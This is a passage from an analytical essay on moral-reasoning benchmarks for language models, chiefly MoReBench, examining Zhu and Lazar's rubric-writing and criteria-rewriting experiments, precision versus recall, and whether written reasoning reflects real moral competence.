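Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics for a case. They counted a point only if neither a measure of text similarity nor GPT-5.4 matched it to a point in the other rubric. Across 11 models and 100 cases, they found 5,748 points that only the models raised and 2,542 that only the philosophers raised, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They chose cases where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, so the ratio may be higher in general.

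The models' rubrics were also longer. In another sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case and the philosophers about 23, so it had more chances to add something new. The rubrics differ in content too, with 45% of the points unique to models concerning practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting concrete steps. The two sides are about even on consequences, harms and benefits, with 878 points unique to the models and 917 to the philosophers.

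In one case, a music journalist has to decide whether to write a retrospective on a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosophers pointed out that another journalist might write the piece anyway, and that the rest of the band may be blameless. Only GPT-5.4 suggested consulting an editor and noted that the journalist's lifelong fandom could bias them. Both sets of points are useful, though Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' additions may count as advice about how to reason rather than moral considerations.

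### Rewriting the philosophers' criteria

The most serious criticism of MoReBench is that many of its criteria break its own generality rule. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas and proposed rewrites of any that seemed tied to one line of argument, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%.

In one dilemma, a user hesitates over medication a therapist has recommended. The original criterion requires the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist "with an unclear path forward". The new version requires it to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options and future care. The objection to the original seems fair, because a good answer could easily omit the therapist's uncertainty.

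Rescoring the same answers with the new criteria raised the average for 13 models from 70.9% to 89.3%. Each model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. Zhu and Lazar infer that the wording of the criteria, rather than weak reasoning, explains much of the original shortfall.

The figure of 44% depends on how strict the checker is. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% of the human criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43% and Kimi K2.5 30%. All three rejected the same 23.8%. If only that share needed rewriting and each rewrite raised scores as much as before, the gain would be about 10 points instead of 18.4.

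All three checkers also rejected the philosophers' criteria more often than any of the 14 models' criteria. This agreement is meaningful evidence, but all three checkers are language models and may prefer criteria written in a familiar style. The rule is about what most good answers would include, so researchers could test the criteria against it more directly by collecting good answers and counting how many meet each criterion.

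The new criteria may also be too easy. Zhu and Lazar rescored five models separately on the changed and unchanged criteria:

| Criteria | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|
| Changed (5,043) | 52 to 59% | 94 to 97% |
| Unchanged (6,407) | 84 to 88% | 85 to 88% |

Models met about 86% of the criteria that had passed the check unchanged, and nearly all of the rewritten ones. If rewriting had only removed excess detail, one might expect the two rates to be similar. If models had met the rewritten criteria at the 86% rate, roughly three quarters of the gain would remain. This suggests that most of the improvement is a fair correction and some of it comes from a lower standard, although the estimate ignores the weights and assumes that the two groups should be equally hard.

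Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher and a model had written similar criteria for the same dilemma. The same answers met 81.4% of the philosophers' criteria and 89.4% of the models'. One pair concerns a student who wants to keep a German shepherd at college. The philosopher's criterion is that the answer "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. The model's criterion is that the answer "considers" the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit the dog. One answer met the model's criterion but not the philosopher's.

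Zhu and Lazar regard the extra demands in the human version as obstacles, since a criterion should test one thing. This is a fair criticism of "suitable and humane", which tests two. But assessing whether a room is suitable is harder than considering whether it is, and a philosopher may have chosen the word for that reason. A test that gives credit for considering something can't distinguish a careful assessment from a passing mention.

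After the rewrite, the benchmark is also less useful for comparing models. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scores 89.0% and GPT-5.4 scores 89.9%. They scored 69.7% and 70.2% under the original criteria, so the rewrite isn't the only reason for the small gap. Either moral analysis of this kind no longer requires a large model, or neither version of the rubric measures what larger models do better. Scoring the low, medium and high-quality arguments that MoReBench's experts wrote would help test the new criteria. If the scores no longer separated the three levels, the rewrite would have removed something important.

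A rubric can instead use the same few criteria for every case, rather than thousands of separate ones. In *MORU (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty)*, a test with questions about alien life, human welfare and digital minds, a model marks each answer on whichever of 17 fixed dimensions apply, such as moral consideration. Nobody has to guess which details a good answer will mention, and scores are easier to compare across cases. But fixed dimensions can't measure whether an answer mentions the fact that decides a particular case, such as the blameless members of the band.

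### Listing considerations and weighing them

A list of considerations doesn't settle what to do. An answer would get full marks on the sample rubric for Ana's case if it covered the deadline, her father and the phone call, even if it concluded that she should have sold the drill. MoReBench is better because it also has criteria for the conclusion and its justification, but identifying considerations is still its largest dimension. Some of its criteria for logical process also give credit just for mentioning a consideration, as the climbing rubric shows.

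Zhu and Lazar partly accept this. They write that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible, and that writing a rubric is a different task from organising an analysis. They split moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. The rubric-writing experiment is their evidence for the first two. They rely on the higher scores after the rewrite as evidence for weighing, because those scores are for full analyses.

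The evidence that models can weigh considerations is much weaker than the evidence for the first two abilities. Many of the rewritten criteria require an answer to "address" or "recognise" something, so an answer can meet them by just mentioning it. When a criterion does require an answer to weigh a risk "appropriately", the judge has to decide what is appropriate and answer yes or no. Zhu and Lazar say that testing whether a recommendation fits the argument would require checks for fallacies and coherence that the rubric method can't provide. They still conclude that models can weigh considerations and give a reasonable analysis, which goes further than their results support.

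A test of argument reconstruction, in which a model reads a passage and identifies the conclusions its premises support, can penalise indiscriminate listing. If a passage supports two conclusions, the test can give a lower score to a model that lists those two and six others than to a model that lists only the two.

| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two correct conclusions | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 100% |
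| The same two and six others | 2/8 = 25% | 2/2 = 100% | 40% |

A coverage measure is based only on recall, so it would give both models 100%. The second model's F1 score is lower because F1 also counts precision. A model that can't tell which conclusions follow shouldn't get full credit for including them all.

Zhu and Lazar's measure of captured criteria tests only recall, so adding items to a model's rubric cannot lower its score. By text similarity alone, 83% of the considerations in the models' rubrics had no close match in the human ones. Zhu and Lazar treat these unmatched points as evidence that the models identified considerations the philosophers missed, but a test that rewarded precision would count them as errors.

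Neither interpretation is right for all of them. A passage's premises largely determine its conclusions, so it is fair to penalise extra conclusions. A dilemma has no complete list of relevant considerations, so penalising extra points would mark a model down for good ones that the philosophers missed. NoRA has this problem, since it takes marks off for reasonable actions that its annotators didn't list. For dilemmas, it would be fairer to have people judge whether each extra point is relevant and penalise only the irrelevant ones. Under MoReBench's instructions to rubric writers, a good answer doesn't highlight morally irrelevant factors, so a rubric can penalise irrelevant points. But a rubric writer can't anticipate all of them, and fewer than a tenth of the criteria have negative weights.

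### Performance and competence

Even a perfect rubric would assess only what a model writes. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which means producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which requires more. Zhu and Lazar summarise the paper's position as being that current tests show at most performance, not the kind of competence that would justify deeper confidence in a model's moral reasoning.

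The distinction matters because a model could write a good analysis without the considerations in it influencing its judgement. It may have learned that essays about dilemmas usually mention the people affected, the long-term consequences and the value of trust. Such a model would do well on MoReBench but might still decide badly in a case that doesn't resemble an essay question. Zhu and Lazar cite research by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. They accept that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons, and they limit their optimism to structured dilemmas with explicit analysis.

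In one experiment, Chiu and colleagues tested whether written reasoning affects the decision by replacing three models' thinking traces with arguments written by experts. The models changed their choice in 1 to 10% of cases when the argument supported their original choice, and in 81 to 92% when it supported the other action. Chiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the traces guide the answers.

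The experiment shows that a model's choice depends heavily on the text in its trace, but not that a trace the model writes itself contains all its reasons. The result also casts some doubt on the claim that models weigh considerations well, because these models adopted whichever conclusion the inserted argument supported. Still, following a good argument may be reasonable in a dilemma with two defensible answers. Researchers could learn more by inserting bad arguments, such as the low-quality ones the experts had already written, and counting how often the models still switched.
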